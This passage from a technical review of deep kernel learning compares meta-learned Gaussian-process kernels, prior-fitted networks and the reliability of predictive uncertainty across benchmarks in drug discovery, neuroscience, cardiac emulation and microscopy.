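Adapting the kernel to each task helps when tasks need different features, as sine waves of different frequencies do. In the DKT experiments, every wave had the same frequency, so two shared features, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, were enough. Tossou and colleagues also varied the frequency, from 0.5 to 2, and no fixed pair of features fits all those waves. If an encoder can estimate a task's frequency $\omega_t$ from ten points, the network can compute $\sin\omega_t x$ and $\cos\omega_t x$ instead.

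Their main comparison was with R2-D2, an earlier method that shares one linear deep kernel across tasks. ADKL had lower errors on the sine waves and on two collections of drug-discovery tasks, one with 7,620 tasks and the other with 3,842. On the sine waves, its mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.33 with a linear base kernel and between 0.62 and 0.88 with an RBF base kernel. Tossou and colleagues blame the higher error on the RBF length-scale, which ADKL still shares across all tasks.

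ADKL uses the support targets twice, first to compute the kernel and then to condition the GP. Since $\mathbf{z}_t$ is a single value, the error bars leave out uncertainty about which kernel suits the task.

### Fitting only the base kernel

Chen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Deep Kernel Fitting with Implicit Function Theorem (ADKF-IFT), shares the network weights $\mathbf{w}$ and fits the base-kernel parameters $\theta$ to each task. They expect two related tasks to differ in noise or length-scale more often than in the features they need. Let $L_t^S$ be the negative log marginal likelihood of the support set, and $L_t^Q$ the negative log probability of the query targets given the support set. The method solves two nested problems:

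$$\theta_t^*(\mathbf{w}) = \arg\min_\theta L_t^S(\mathbf{w},\theta), \qquad \min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_t L_t^Q\big(\mathbf{w},\theta_t^*(\mathbf{w})\big).$$

A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and compute the features of their support and query inputs.
2. For each task, hold the features fixed and fit $\theta$ to the support set with a standard optimiser.
3. Compute the query loss with the fitted $\theta_t^*$.
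4. Work out how this loss changes with the network weights, average over the tasks, and update the weights.

The fourth item is the difficult one, because changing the weights also changes the best $\theta$. The gradient therefore has a direct and an indirect part:

$$\frac{dL_t^Q}{d\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\partial L_t^Q}{\partial \mathbf{w}} + \frac{\partial L_t^Q}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta_t^*}{d\mathbf{w}}.$$

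MAML would get the last factor by differentiating through every step of the inner optimiser. The implicit function theorem needs only the end point. At the optimum, $\partial L_t^S/\partial\theta$ is zero. When the weights change slightly, $\theta_t^*$ must move so that this derivative stays zero, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta_t^*}{d\mathbf{w}} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_t^S}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_t^S}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mathbf{w}^\top}.$$

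The matrix to invert has one row per base-kernel parameter. With a signal variance, a length-scale and a noise variance, it is 3 × 3, so no approximation is needed.

In the earlier example with two noise-free targets, 1 and 0.5, the best signal variance is 0.625 at a correlation of 0.8. The second derivative of the support loss with respect to the signal variance is 2.56, and the mixed derivative with respect to signal variance and correlation is −3.56. The theorem therefore gives $3.56/2.56 = 1.39$ as the derivative of the best signal variance with respect to the correlation. If a change in the weights raises the correlation to 0.81, the best signal variance should rise by about 0.014, and solving the problem again gives a rise of 0.015. The derivative doesn't depend on how many steps the optimiser took, provided that it reached the optimum.

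This scheme reduces to ordinary DKL if it adapts every parameter, and to DKT if it adapts none and uses the marginal likelihood of the whole task as the outer loss.

### Results on molecules

Chen and colleagues tested the method on FS-Mol, a benchmark with 4,938 training tasks and 157 test tasks. Each task is to predict how strongly molecules act on one protein. The table gives results with 64 support molecules. The 111 regression test tasks are scored by $R^2$, the share of variance the predictions explain, and classification by the gain in area under the precision–recall curve over random guessing.

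| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| GP on molecular fingerprints | 0.181 | 0.171 |
| Prototypical networks | – | 0.271 |
| DKT | 0.321 | 0.271 |
| ADKF-IFT | 0.340 | 0.285 |

Most of the improvement over the single-task methods comes from learning across tasks, which DKT already does. Standard DKL, fitted separately to each test task, did poorly. Its average rank among eight regression methods was 4.4 with 16 support molecules and 6.4 with 256. At every support set size, it ranked below an ordinary GP on fingerprints (fixed lists of a molecule's substructures).

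For classification, ADKF-IFT beat DKT significantly at every support size. For regression, the difference was significant with 64 or more molecules but not with 16 or 32. This makes sense because a few noisy measurements can hardly determine even three parameters, and values learned from other tasks may work just as well.

Refitting the base kernel only at test time, on top of a network trained by DKT, did not improve on DKT. Training has to take this refitting into account while the network learns its features. The indirect part of the gradient is less clearly necessary. Chen and colleagues report that leaving it out consistently made results worse, and for regression the difference was significant at every support size. For classification, however, their tests found no significant difference with 32, 64 or 128 support molecules.

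They also used the learned features as inputs to GPs for four design problems outside FS-Mol, refitting the base kernel each time. The table gives the average negative log likelihood on test molecules (lower is better).

| Features | Docking | Antibiotics | Antivirals | Solar materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 1.138 | 1.669 | 4.601 | 1.091 |
| DKT | 1.167 | 1.602 | 4.975 | 1.026 |
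| ADKF-IFT | 1.137 | 1.496 | 4.781 | 0.996 |

ADKF-IFT's features beat DKT's on all four. Fingerprints, which involve no learning at all, tied with them on docking and did better on antivirals.

### The return of the inner loop

DKT's main appeal was that it had no inner loop. ADKF-IFT adds one back, but it is much lighter than MAML's because it fits three numbers instead of a whole network, passes no gradients through the network while fitting them, and doesn't store the optimization steps. At test time, ADKF-IFT took about 2.5 times as long as DKT but was still much faster than MAML.

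The claim that a simple hierarchical model can replace meta-learning routines without losing accuracy therefore needs qualifying. In regression on FS-Mol, the simpler model had no measurable loss with 32 or fewer examples, but lost about 0.02 in $R^2$ with 64. Whether avoiding that loss justifies a second level of optimisation depends on the application. Neither method is fully hierarchical, since DKT assumes that all tasks share the same kernel parameters and ADKF-IFT mostly estimates them afresh for each task. A fully hierarchical model would learn a population distribution over these parameters and integrate over each task's values, as in the earlier hospital example.

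### Overfitting to the training tasks

DKT fits thousands or millions of shared weights by maximum likelihood, on the grounds that many tasks together determine them. In *PACOH*, Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when there are few tasks. Like DKT, one of their baselines, MLL-GP, maximises the summed log marginal likelihood of all the tasks, but it also learns a mean function. On two synthetic collections of tasks, its error was clearly lower on the training tasks than on new ones. The gap was largest with fewer than about 100 training tasks and vanished as the number grew. This supports DKT's argument for the sine-wave experiment, which had many tasks, but counts against it for the head-pose experiment, which had few.

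Their remedy puts a prior on the shared parameters themselves, which they call a hyper-prior. If $\phi$ stands for all the shared parameters, each of the $n$ tasks has $m$ points, and $p(\phi)$ is a broad Gaussian centred on zero, the resulting distribution satisfies

$$\log q(\phi) = \log p(\phi) + \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\mathbf{y}_i\mid X_i,\phi) + \text{constant}.$$

They derive it by minimising a PAC-Bayesian bound, an upper limit on the expected error on new tasks that holds with high probability. The factor $1/(m+1)$ makes a task with nine points count about as much as a single point. The hyper-prior dominates when there are few tasks, but it hardly matters once there are many.

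The method, PACOH-GP, keeps several copies of the network. Each update moves every copy towards higher probability and pushes the copies apart. Predictions average over all the copies, so PACOH-GP integrates over the level of the model where DKT uses point estimates. With only one copy, it would reduce to training with weight decay.

The table compares the methods on five collections of regression tasks. Calibration error here measures the gap between the share of test data that the predicted confidence regions are stated to contain and the share they actually contain.

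| Tasks | RMSE, plain GP | RMSE, MLL-GP | RMSE, MAML | RMSE, PACOH-GP | Calibration, plain GP | Calibration, MLL-GP | Calibration, PACOH-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (Cauchy) | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Laser tuning | 0.876 | 0.974 | 0.730 | 0.376 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| Coma scores | 2.240 | 1.654 | 1.895 | 1.498 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
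| Blood tests | 2.768 | 2.634 | 2.413 | 2.361 | 0.277 | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| Temperature sensors | 0.276 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.098 |

MLL-GP had a higher error than MAML on three of the five collections. On the laser data it did worse than a plain GP that had not been trained on any other task. It was less well calibrated than the plain GP on the last three collections, even though its predictions there were more accurate. These results contradict the claim that a shared deep kernel can replace MAML "without loss of accuracy".

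PACOH-GP, the GP with the hyper-prior, was more accurate than MAML on four of the five collections and better calibrated than MLL-GP on all five. On the temperature sensor data, it was slightly less accurate than both. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hyper-prior from that of averaging over several networks.

A safeguard that takes less computation is to hold out some tasks and stop training when performance on them stops improving. Chen and colleagues did this on FS-Mol even though they had almost 5,000 training tasks.

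### Choosing the next experiment

Bad error bars waste experiments in Bayesian optimisation, where the next input to try is commonly the one with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. *Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates* (Wistuba and Grabocka, 2021) uses a deep kernel trained across tasks to tune the settings of machine-learning algorithms. Each task is one dataset, an input is a choice of settings, and the target is the resulting validation score.

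Scores have different ranges on different datasets, and a few trials on a new dataset don't reveal its range. Wistuba and Grabocka therefore rescale the targets randomly during training. For each training task, they draw limits $l<u$ from the range of all observed scores and replace $y$ with $(y-l)/(u-l)$, so the kernel has to work at many scales. Random rescaling addresses differences in scale without an inner loop, while ADKF-IFT handles these and other differences between tasks by refitting.

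The table gives the regret after the last trial. Regret is the gap in score between the best setting found and the best one available, as a percentage of the range of scores. A "warm start" begins with five settings that should do well on the source tasks.

| Method | AdaBoost, 50 trials | GLMNet, 100 trials | SVM, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.16 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary GP | 2.23 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
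| Ordinary GP, warm start | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Shared network, linear kernel, warm start | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Shared deep kernel, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The deep kernel was best throughout, although its lead over the warm-started GP on AdaBoost was not statistically significant. Good starting points alone account for much of the gain over an ordinary GP.

The last method also fine-tunes the whole deep kernel, including the network, on the new task. Without fine-tuning, the search concentrated too early on settings that already looked good and could get stuck in a local optimum. Wistuba and Grabocka attribute this problem to the trained network's strong prior. In the GLMNet and SVM tests, the network had learned from only 29 source datasets, so the problem may be another case of overfitting to the training tasks.

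In *Optimizing Closed-Loop Performance with Data from Similar Systems*, Chakrabarty (2022) applied the method to tuning a controller. He simulated 20 versions of a nonlinear system with different physical parameters and recorded 50 trials on each. On a new version, starting from five measurements, the deep kernel's median regret was a hundred times lower than an ordinary GP's within ten trials. The test was easy because the source and target systems had the same equations with two unknown constants, only one setting needed tuning, and the ordinary GP had no access to the source data, even for a warm start. Chakrabarty noticed that refitting the base kernel to the new system improved the results further, but he left this step out to save computation during tuning.

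### Training tasks generated from a theory

When real tasks are scarce, a scientific theory can supply artificial ones. In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025), Zakirov and Tkačik did this for neurons in the retina. According to the theory of efficient coding, these neurons transmit as much information about natural scenes as they can with limited activity. Zakirov and Tkačik trained a network to do the same, extracted the pattern of light that each of its artificial neurons responds to, and made 490 tasks from these patterns. Each task is to predict one artificial neuron's response to an image.

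They trained a deep kernel on these tasks with a two-level procedure similar to ADKF-IFT. They then froze the feature extractor and applied it to recordings from 86 neurons in one mouse retina. For each neuron, they fitted the RBF kernel's parameters and a linear layer between the features and the kernel. The linear layer was essential, presumably because real neurons only roughly follow the theory.

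With 64 or more training images, the kernel predicted responses significantly better than an RBF kernel on the pixels, and better than the same network with random weights. At 512 images, the median gain in correlation over random weights was 0.049. With eight images or fewer, a simple standard model of retinal neurons did better.

To check that the theory itself contributed, Zakirov and Tkačik trained another network on generic tasks derived from image statistics. The theory-based kernel was significantly better with 32 to 512 images, but not with 1,024 or 1,452. The theory helped most when data were limited, as expected of a prior. The theory-based kernel also assigned a higher predictive probability to the observed responses than the RBF kernel did, though this comparison did not include a deep kernel trained only on the recordings.

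### Networks that predict in a single pass

Prior-fitted networks take the idea of artificial tasks further and drop the kernel. They are transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The network receives a dataset $D$ and a new input $x$, and outputs a distribution $q$ for the target. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

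over datasets from the prior. The best possible $q$ is the exact Bayesian prediction under that prior. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the approach, likens it to meta-learning on synthetic instead of real data.

On a new dataset, the network's weights stay fixed and one forward pass gives the predictions, with no inner loop and no matrix to factorise. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation for inference from test time to a single pretraining phase. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) adds that each training batch contains newly sampled datasets, so the network trains on as much variety as the prior allows. It should therefore not overfit to a small set of training tasks, which is the problem PACOH addresses.

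In principle, prior-fitted networks also handle uncertainty about the kernel better than ADKF-IFT does. Suppose the prior draws a random length-scale for each dataset and then a function from the corresponding GP. The exact prediction averages over all the length-scales that fit the data. A single support example gives no information about the length-scale, so type-II maximum likelihood would pick one arbitrarily, while a well-trained prior-fitted network would widen its error bars to account for all the plausible length-scales.

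*α-PFN* (2026) notes that researchers have used these networks to approximate GP regression accurately for Bayesian optimisation, which is also what Wistuba and Grabocka used their deep kernel for. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) reports that these networks have matched or surpassed classical methods on tabular benchmarks, but warns that performance depends on how well the prior fits the task.

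That dependence is the main reason to keep a deep kernel in some applications. Someone with a few hundred related assays but no way to simulate realistic ones can train a deep kernel on the assays themselves. A GP also computes its variance from an explicit formula. With an RBF kernel, this formula guarantees wide error bars for inputs whose features lie far from those of the support set. A prior-fitted network learns its error bars from synthetic examples, and its training doesn't determine how wide they will be on a dataset unlike any the prior produces.

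## What the predictive variance measures and how accurate it is

A trained DKL model's predictive variance for a new measurement has two parts, as in any GP. The epistemic part comes from the usual GP variance formula, applied to the network's features. Assuming those features are exactly right, it measures how much the functions that remain plausible after training vary at that input. The aleatoric part is one noise variance, the same for every input.

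### What the variance leaves out

Both parts are calculated as if the network weights and kernel parameters were known, so they leave out the variance that arises because different weights give different predictions. In the earlier example with two equally probable sets of weights, that variance contributed 0.15 to the total of 0.69.

The variance also leaves out errors caused by a wrong model. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, but the network's features keep only $x_1$. If $x_2$ has standard deviation 1 in the training data, the fitted noise variance will be at least 1, because the model can fit the effect of $x_2$ only as noise. For a test input with $x_2 = 5$, the prediction is off by about 5, but the predicted standard deviation is still about 1. More training data of the same kind would shrink the epistemic part of the variance towards zero without reducing this error.

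Standard DKL also can't represent noise that varies with the input. In one set of simulated targets for white wines, the noise standard deviation ranges from 0.17 to 0.78, with the same average variance as noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.47. A model that uses 0.47 everywhere overestimates the standard deviation by a factor of nearly three where the noise is lowest and underestimates it by 40% where the noise is highest.

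The wrong noise level also distorts the epistemic part, because the formula gives precise and noisy observations equal weight. With one training point and a prior variance of 1, the epistemic variance at that point should be 0.03 if the noise standard deviation there is 0.17, and 0.38 if it is 0.78. With a constant noise standard deviation of 0.47, the formula gives 0.18 in both cases.

### Surprising targets do not widen the error bars locally

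The targets affect the predictive variance only through the choice of kernel, because the variance formula does not contain them. Suppose two training points are one length-scale apart in feature space, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. The epistemic variance halfway between them is 0.087, whether the targets are both 1 or are 3 and −3, even though a difference as large as the second is a six-standard-deviation event under this kernel.

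Refitting the kernel makes the epistemic variance depend on the targets again, but not in a very useful way. If the ratio of noise to signal variance stays fixed, the best signal variance is 0.59 for targets 1 and 1, and 18.2 for targets 3 and −3. The epistemic variance halfway between the points is then 0.05 and 1.6 respectively. But the signal variance multiplies the whole formula, so an unexpected target in one place widens the error bars by the same factor everywhere.

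Retraining the network can have a local effect by moving the two points apart in feature space. But this separation makes the surprising targets easier to fit, and the variance is still conditional on the new features being right.

### What common tests miss

Most papers on DKL report the log likelihood of test data. The test points usually come from a random split of the same dataset, so they lie among the training points and provide little evidence about the accuracy of error bars elsewhere. A network can score well even if it gives every unfamiliar input the features of a training point.

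This score also depends only on the total variance. If two models predict the same means, one with noise variance 0.20 and epistemic variance 0.05 gets the same score as one with those values swapped. The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data.

Researchers often test the epistemic part of the variance by checking whether it is higher for images from a different dataset, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This is only a proxy for testing how well it estimates how wrong a prediction may be, because a simple distance from the training data can tell two datasets apart without making any prediction.

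### A benchmark with known posteriors

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression problems for which they could compute the correct uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new targets as follows:

1. Choose between 336 and 4,771 training inputs, depending on the dataset.
2. Draw a true function from a known prior, and add noise of known variance.
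3. Condition the same prior on the training data to get the reference posterior, the distribution of functions that are still plausible to someone who knows how the data arose.

The test problems used three priors (a GP, a sum of decision trees and a small Bayesian neural network) and four noise patterns. The training data covered the whole input space in half the problems and left out the outermost fifth of the inputs in the other half. With ten random repetitions, there were 3,120 problems in total. As a check, the reference posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function values 90% of the time.

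The benchmark compares each method's uncertainty with its posterior risk, the expected loss of its prediction over the functions that remain plausible. Let $\hat a(x)$ be the method's prediction, $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ the mean and variance of the reference posterior, and $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance. For squared error, the posterior risk is

$$R(x) = \sigma^2(x) + v(x) + \big(\hat a(x) - m(x)\big)^2.$$

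The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the sum of the other two is the epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the predictor's bias given this training set, which Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap. If $v$ is 0.05 and the prediction is 0.5 away from the reference mean, the epistemic uncertainty is $0.05 + 0.5^2 = 0.30$, so a method that estimated $v$ perfectly would still miss five-sixths of it.

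They prefer this definition to two common alternatives. The variance $v$ alone can be small where a model fits badly. The squared distance to the one true function is zero wherever a prediction is right, even by luck in a region without data.

### How DKL compared with other methods

Wizgall and colleagues scored 17 methods by the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty. A score of 1 means a method ranks the inputs from least to most uncertain in the correct order, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. For epistemic uncertainty, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. DKL scored 0.38, and a version of SNGP with a separate output for the noise scored 0.65.

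This SNGP and the variational latent GP had the best agreement on both kinds of uncertainty. The variational latent GP is a GP on the original inputs, with a second GP for the noise level. An ordinary exact GP was also among the top three for epistemic uncertainty under every prior, though it can't represent varying noise. Two of the three best methods therefore had no neural network. The benchmark did not rank DUE.

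GP-based methods ranked only about one place higher when the true function came from a GP, and the top three and bottom two methods were the same under all three priors. Testing on functions drawn from a GP therefore does not fully explain the result.

DKL's low score applies to one version of the method. The network had up to three hidden layers and two to eight output features, and training maximised the exact marginal likelihood on all the data at once. Ober and colleagues saw the worst overfitting in this setting. The benchmark did not test DKL with minibatches, a frozen network or a constraint on distances, any of which might have helped.

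The scores also depend only on how a method ranks inputs by uncertainty, so making all its error bars ten times narrower would not change its score. The results therefore show that DKL often misjudged which inputs were more uncertain, but not whether its error bars were the right width overall.

### Why most methods missed their own bias

Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the reference variance $v$ than with the full epistemic uncertainty. For DKL, this is because the formula measures the spread of functions around the model's own mean and does not include the distance between that mean and the reference mean. The two means coincide if the model's prior and noise are correct and its inference is exact, but a trained network rarely meets those conditions.

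One of the 17 methods, DEUP, held back a fifth of the training data and trained a second network to predict the first network's squared error on those points. It was one of the two worst methods for epistemic uncertainty. The squared error at a single noisy point is a very rough measurement of the expected error there, so this result doesn't show that the bias is impossible to learn.

### Whether preserving distances explains SNGP's lead

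SNGP constrains its network to preserve distances, which could explain its lead over DKL, but it also has a different output layer, a model of varying noise and a different training objective. Wizgall and colleagues therefore added spectral normalisation to eight other neural-network methods and retuned each one. As a control, they tuned the same methods with strong weight decay instead.

The method closest to DKL was a Bayesian last layer on an ordinary trained network, which is equivalent to a GP with a linear deep kernel and frozen features. Spectral normalisation raised its rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10, and weight decay raised it by 0.05. Spectral normalisation also cut the prediction error by about half, so better distances may not account for all of the gain. However, the gains in tracking $v$ tended to be largest on the problems where it restored the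 distances most, even after allowing for the change in accuracy.

The constraint made almost no difference for ensembles. Their epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between separately trained networks, so it does not depend on distances in any one network's feature space.

The problem was worse in deeper networks, which preserved distances less well. This is better evidence for the constraint than the earlier image comparisons that also changed the architecture. DKL was not among the eight methods, and it trails SNGP by 0.27, which is much larger than the gain of 0.10.

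### Red wine, white wine and the limits of the proxy

In the same study, Wizgall and colleagues compared these scores with the usual proxy. They trained each method on white wines and tested whether its epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines than for new white ones. They then repeated the test on a subset in which the red and white wines were equally far from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for both tests.

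| Method | All wines | Equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| DKL | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Distance from the training data, no model | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all the wines, the simple distance beat every method in the table except the classifier, which was trained on labelled red wines. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the benchmark. DKL came twelfth out of 17, which is consistent with its weak performance on the benchmark and suggests that its features lost some of the information about distance.

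When red and white wines were matched on distance, that agreement largely disappeared. The ensemble did best, SNGP was close to chance, and DKL was slightly below chance. The red wines differed from the white ones in their combinations of ingredients, such as less sulphur dioxide together with more acidity. Predictions for the red wines should have been more uncertain, because the reference variance was 1.36 times as high for them as for the matched white wines when the true function came from a GP.

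The ensemble detected the red wines better but estimated uncertainty among the white wines less accurately. Among the white wines, its rank correlation with the true variance, after controlling for distance, was 0.37, compared with 0.76 for SNGP and 0.90 for the variational latent GP. A single score for detecting a foreign dataset would not have shown this difference. The equal-distance test had only 134 wines of each colour per run and covers one kind of shift, so it is stronger evidence that the proxy can fail than that ensembles are generally better at detecting subtle shifts.

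### Whether the last layer is enough

DKL places all its epistemic uncertainty after the network. A natural objection is that the earlier layers are uncertain too. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested this for linearised networks. (The first author is not the Wilson who introduced DKL.)

Linearising a trained network replaces it with an approximation that is linear in its weights. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, this approximation is a GP whose mean is the trained network's prediction. If only the last layer's weights can vary, the GP has the linear deep kernel. If all the weights can vary, it has the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs with respect to all its weights.

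The theory compares the two kernels for networks with random weights, as the layer widths and the number of training points grow in fixed proportion. The score is the negative log marginal likelihood per training point, where lower is better. When the layer widths are much larger than the number of training points, both kernels can reach the same minimum with suitable regularisation. When there are many more training points than units in each layer, only the full kernel can reach it, and the last-layer kernel's score goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero. This second case is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, about 625 per feature.

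Training seemed to remove this disadvantage. After training, the last-layer kernel had a lower (better) score than the full kernel on both generated data and standard regression datasets. But the GP's mean is the trained network, so the data-fit term compares the network with targets it has already fitted. Ober and colleagues found that a model with learned features can have a good marginal likelihood and still predict poorly on new data.

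The experiments on held-out data are more convincing. The last-layer version had the better average log likelihood on seven of nine regression datasets, although many of the differences were within the variation between runs. On four image datasets, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues measured how well the variance of the predicted probabilities separated correct predictions from mistakes and from unfamiliar images, and neither version was consistently better.

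They also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative:

| | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for separating correct answers from mistakes | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 0.823 ± 0.025 |
| Time | 2.55 hours | 0.26 hours |
| Memory | 71 GB | 21 GB |

The last-layer version was ten times faster, and the difference in quality was within the variation between runs. They conclude that the last layer is sufficient and suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

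The experiments support the first conclusion well, but not all of the second. Both versions linearise around the same trained network, so neither includes networks that have learned substantially different features. Deep ensembles do, and they had the best results on the image datasets where the study tested them. The comparison shows only that letting the earlier layers vary slightly adds little, so uncertainty about the features may still matter.

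For DKL, the result supports putting a simple GP on a frozen network instead of linearising the whole network. It does not cover joint training or an RBF base kernel, and the GP still cannot distinguish two inputs if the network's features do not.

### Coverage without information in a heart model

Recent applications show other ways error bars can be wrong. Ren, Davies and colleagues wanted to infer the stiffness of five regions of a heart's left ventricle from scans (*Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters*, 2026). Inference needs thousands of simulations of the ventricle filling, and each takes about 20 minutes, so the team ran 5,661 in advance and trained fast statistical models, called emulators, to predict the simulator's output from ten stiffness parameters.

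One study compared eight emulators and kept the three with the most accurate point estimates. The first was a deep-kernel GP, refitted for each test case to a small set of neighbouring simulations. The others were a variational GP on the original parameters and a plain network with one learned error level. The study used each to infer the parameters in 120 test cases and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

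| Emulator | Share of true values inside 95% intervals | Uncertainty left after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Variational GP | 96.3% | under 4% of the prior variance for every parameter |
| Deep-kernel GP | 96.6% | most of the prior variance |
| Plain network | 88.1% | least of the three, but overconfident |

The deep-kernel GP looks well calibrated by coverage, but its intervals were nearly as uninformative as ones that ignored the scan and covered the middle 95% of the uniform prior's range. Because the test parameters came from that same range, such intervals would also have contained about 95% of the true values. The deep-kernel GP's point estimates were still the second most accurate. Ren and colleagues increased the number of posterior samples to check that the uninformative intervals were not a sampling problem, and then chose the variational GP.

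This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Ober and colleagues found. Local fitting may be the cause, since the deep-kernel GP used only a small part of the data for each case, while the variational GP used all the simulations. The study did not include a deep-kernel GP trained on the full set, so it can't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the smaller sample.

### Uncertainty as a guide to the next measurement

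Automated microscopes often use DKL's variance to choose where to measure next. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) compared three models for this purpose on recorded images and spectra of one specimen. Each model predicted a feature of the spectrum from the local image, and a simulated controller with limited time chose between taking more images and measuring more spectra.

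DKL had the lowest error of the three when trained on the full dataset. Under the limited budget, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted the specimen as a whole more accurately, partly because DKL needed more spectra before its predictions became useful. However, measuring where DKL was most uncertain was an especially effective way to find the strongest response. The best surrogate therefore depended on whether the aim was to map the whole specimen or to find that response.

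Kalinin also used 300 spectra hidden from the models to check whether the true prediction error fell when uncertainty fell after a measurement. For DKL and the random forest, changes in uncertainty and error from one step to the next had little association. For a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout, the association was negative, so its uncertainty could fall as its error rose.

The weak link between DKL's variance and its accuracy is unsurprising, since the variance formula does not use the targets. Kalinin also retrained the models after each spectrum, and retraining can change the variance for reasons unrelated to accuracy. He points out that DKL's variance is conditional on the fitted weights and warns against treating it as a measure of learning progress. His test does not rule out a benefit over many steps, and the good results in finding strong responses suggest the variance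 still contains useful information.

### Quality and cost compared with deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are the usual standard of comparison for these methods. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), calls them the gold standard and attributes their quality to networks that have settled on different solutions. But the survey finds that good uncertainty estimates do not always require heavy computation. It places DUE, along with DUQ and DDU, in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs with a single network.

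These ratings are qualitative and apply to detection. Postels and colleagues found that DDU did worse than plain softmax entropy on a different task, ranking mistakes on corrupted images.

The recent measurements are mixed. Ensembles did best in the image tests of Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues and on the red wines at equal distance from the training data. In the benchmark with known posteriors, they ranked below SNGP, the variational latent GP and the exact GP for epistemic uncertainty. This may be partly because Wizgall and colleagues used only ten members. They calculate that the noise in the variance of ten predictions is enough to limit the rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 predictions.

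An ensemble of 128 separately trained networks would rarely be practical, because training time, memory and prediction time all grow in proportion to the number of members. DKL needs only one network. Even a smaller ensemble can require too much computation on a large dataset, and Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues left ensembles out of their ImageNet test for this reason.

On small tabular datasets, the exact GP is an alternative to DKL and the ensemble that needs less compute, because it has no network to train. It also ranked the inputs by epistemic uncertainty better than either of them in the benchmark. Exact inference is still manageable with a few thousand training points.
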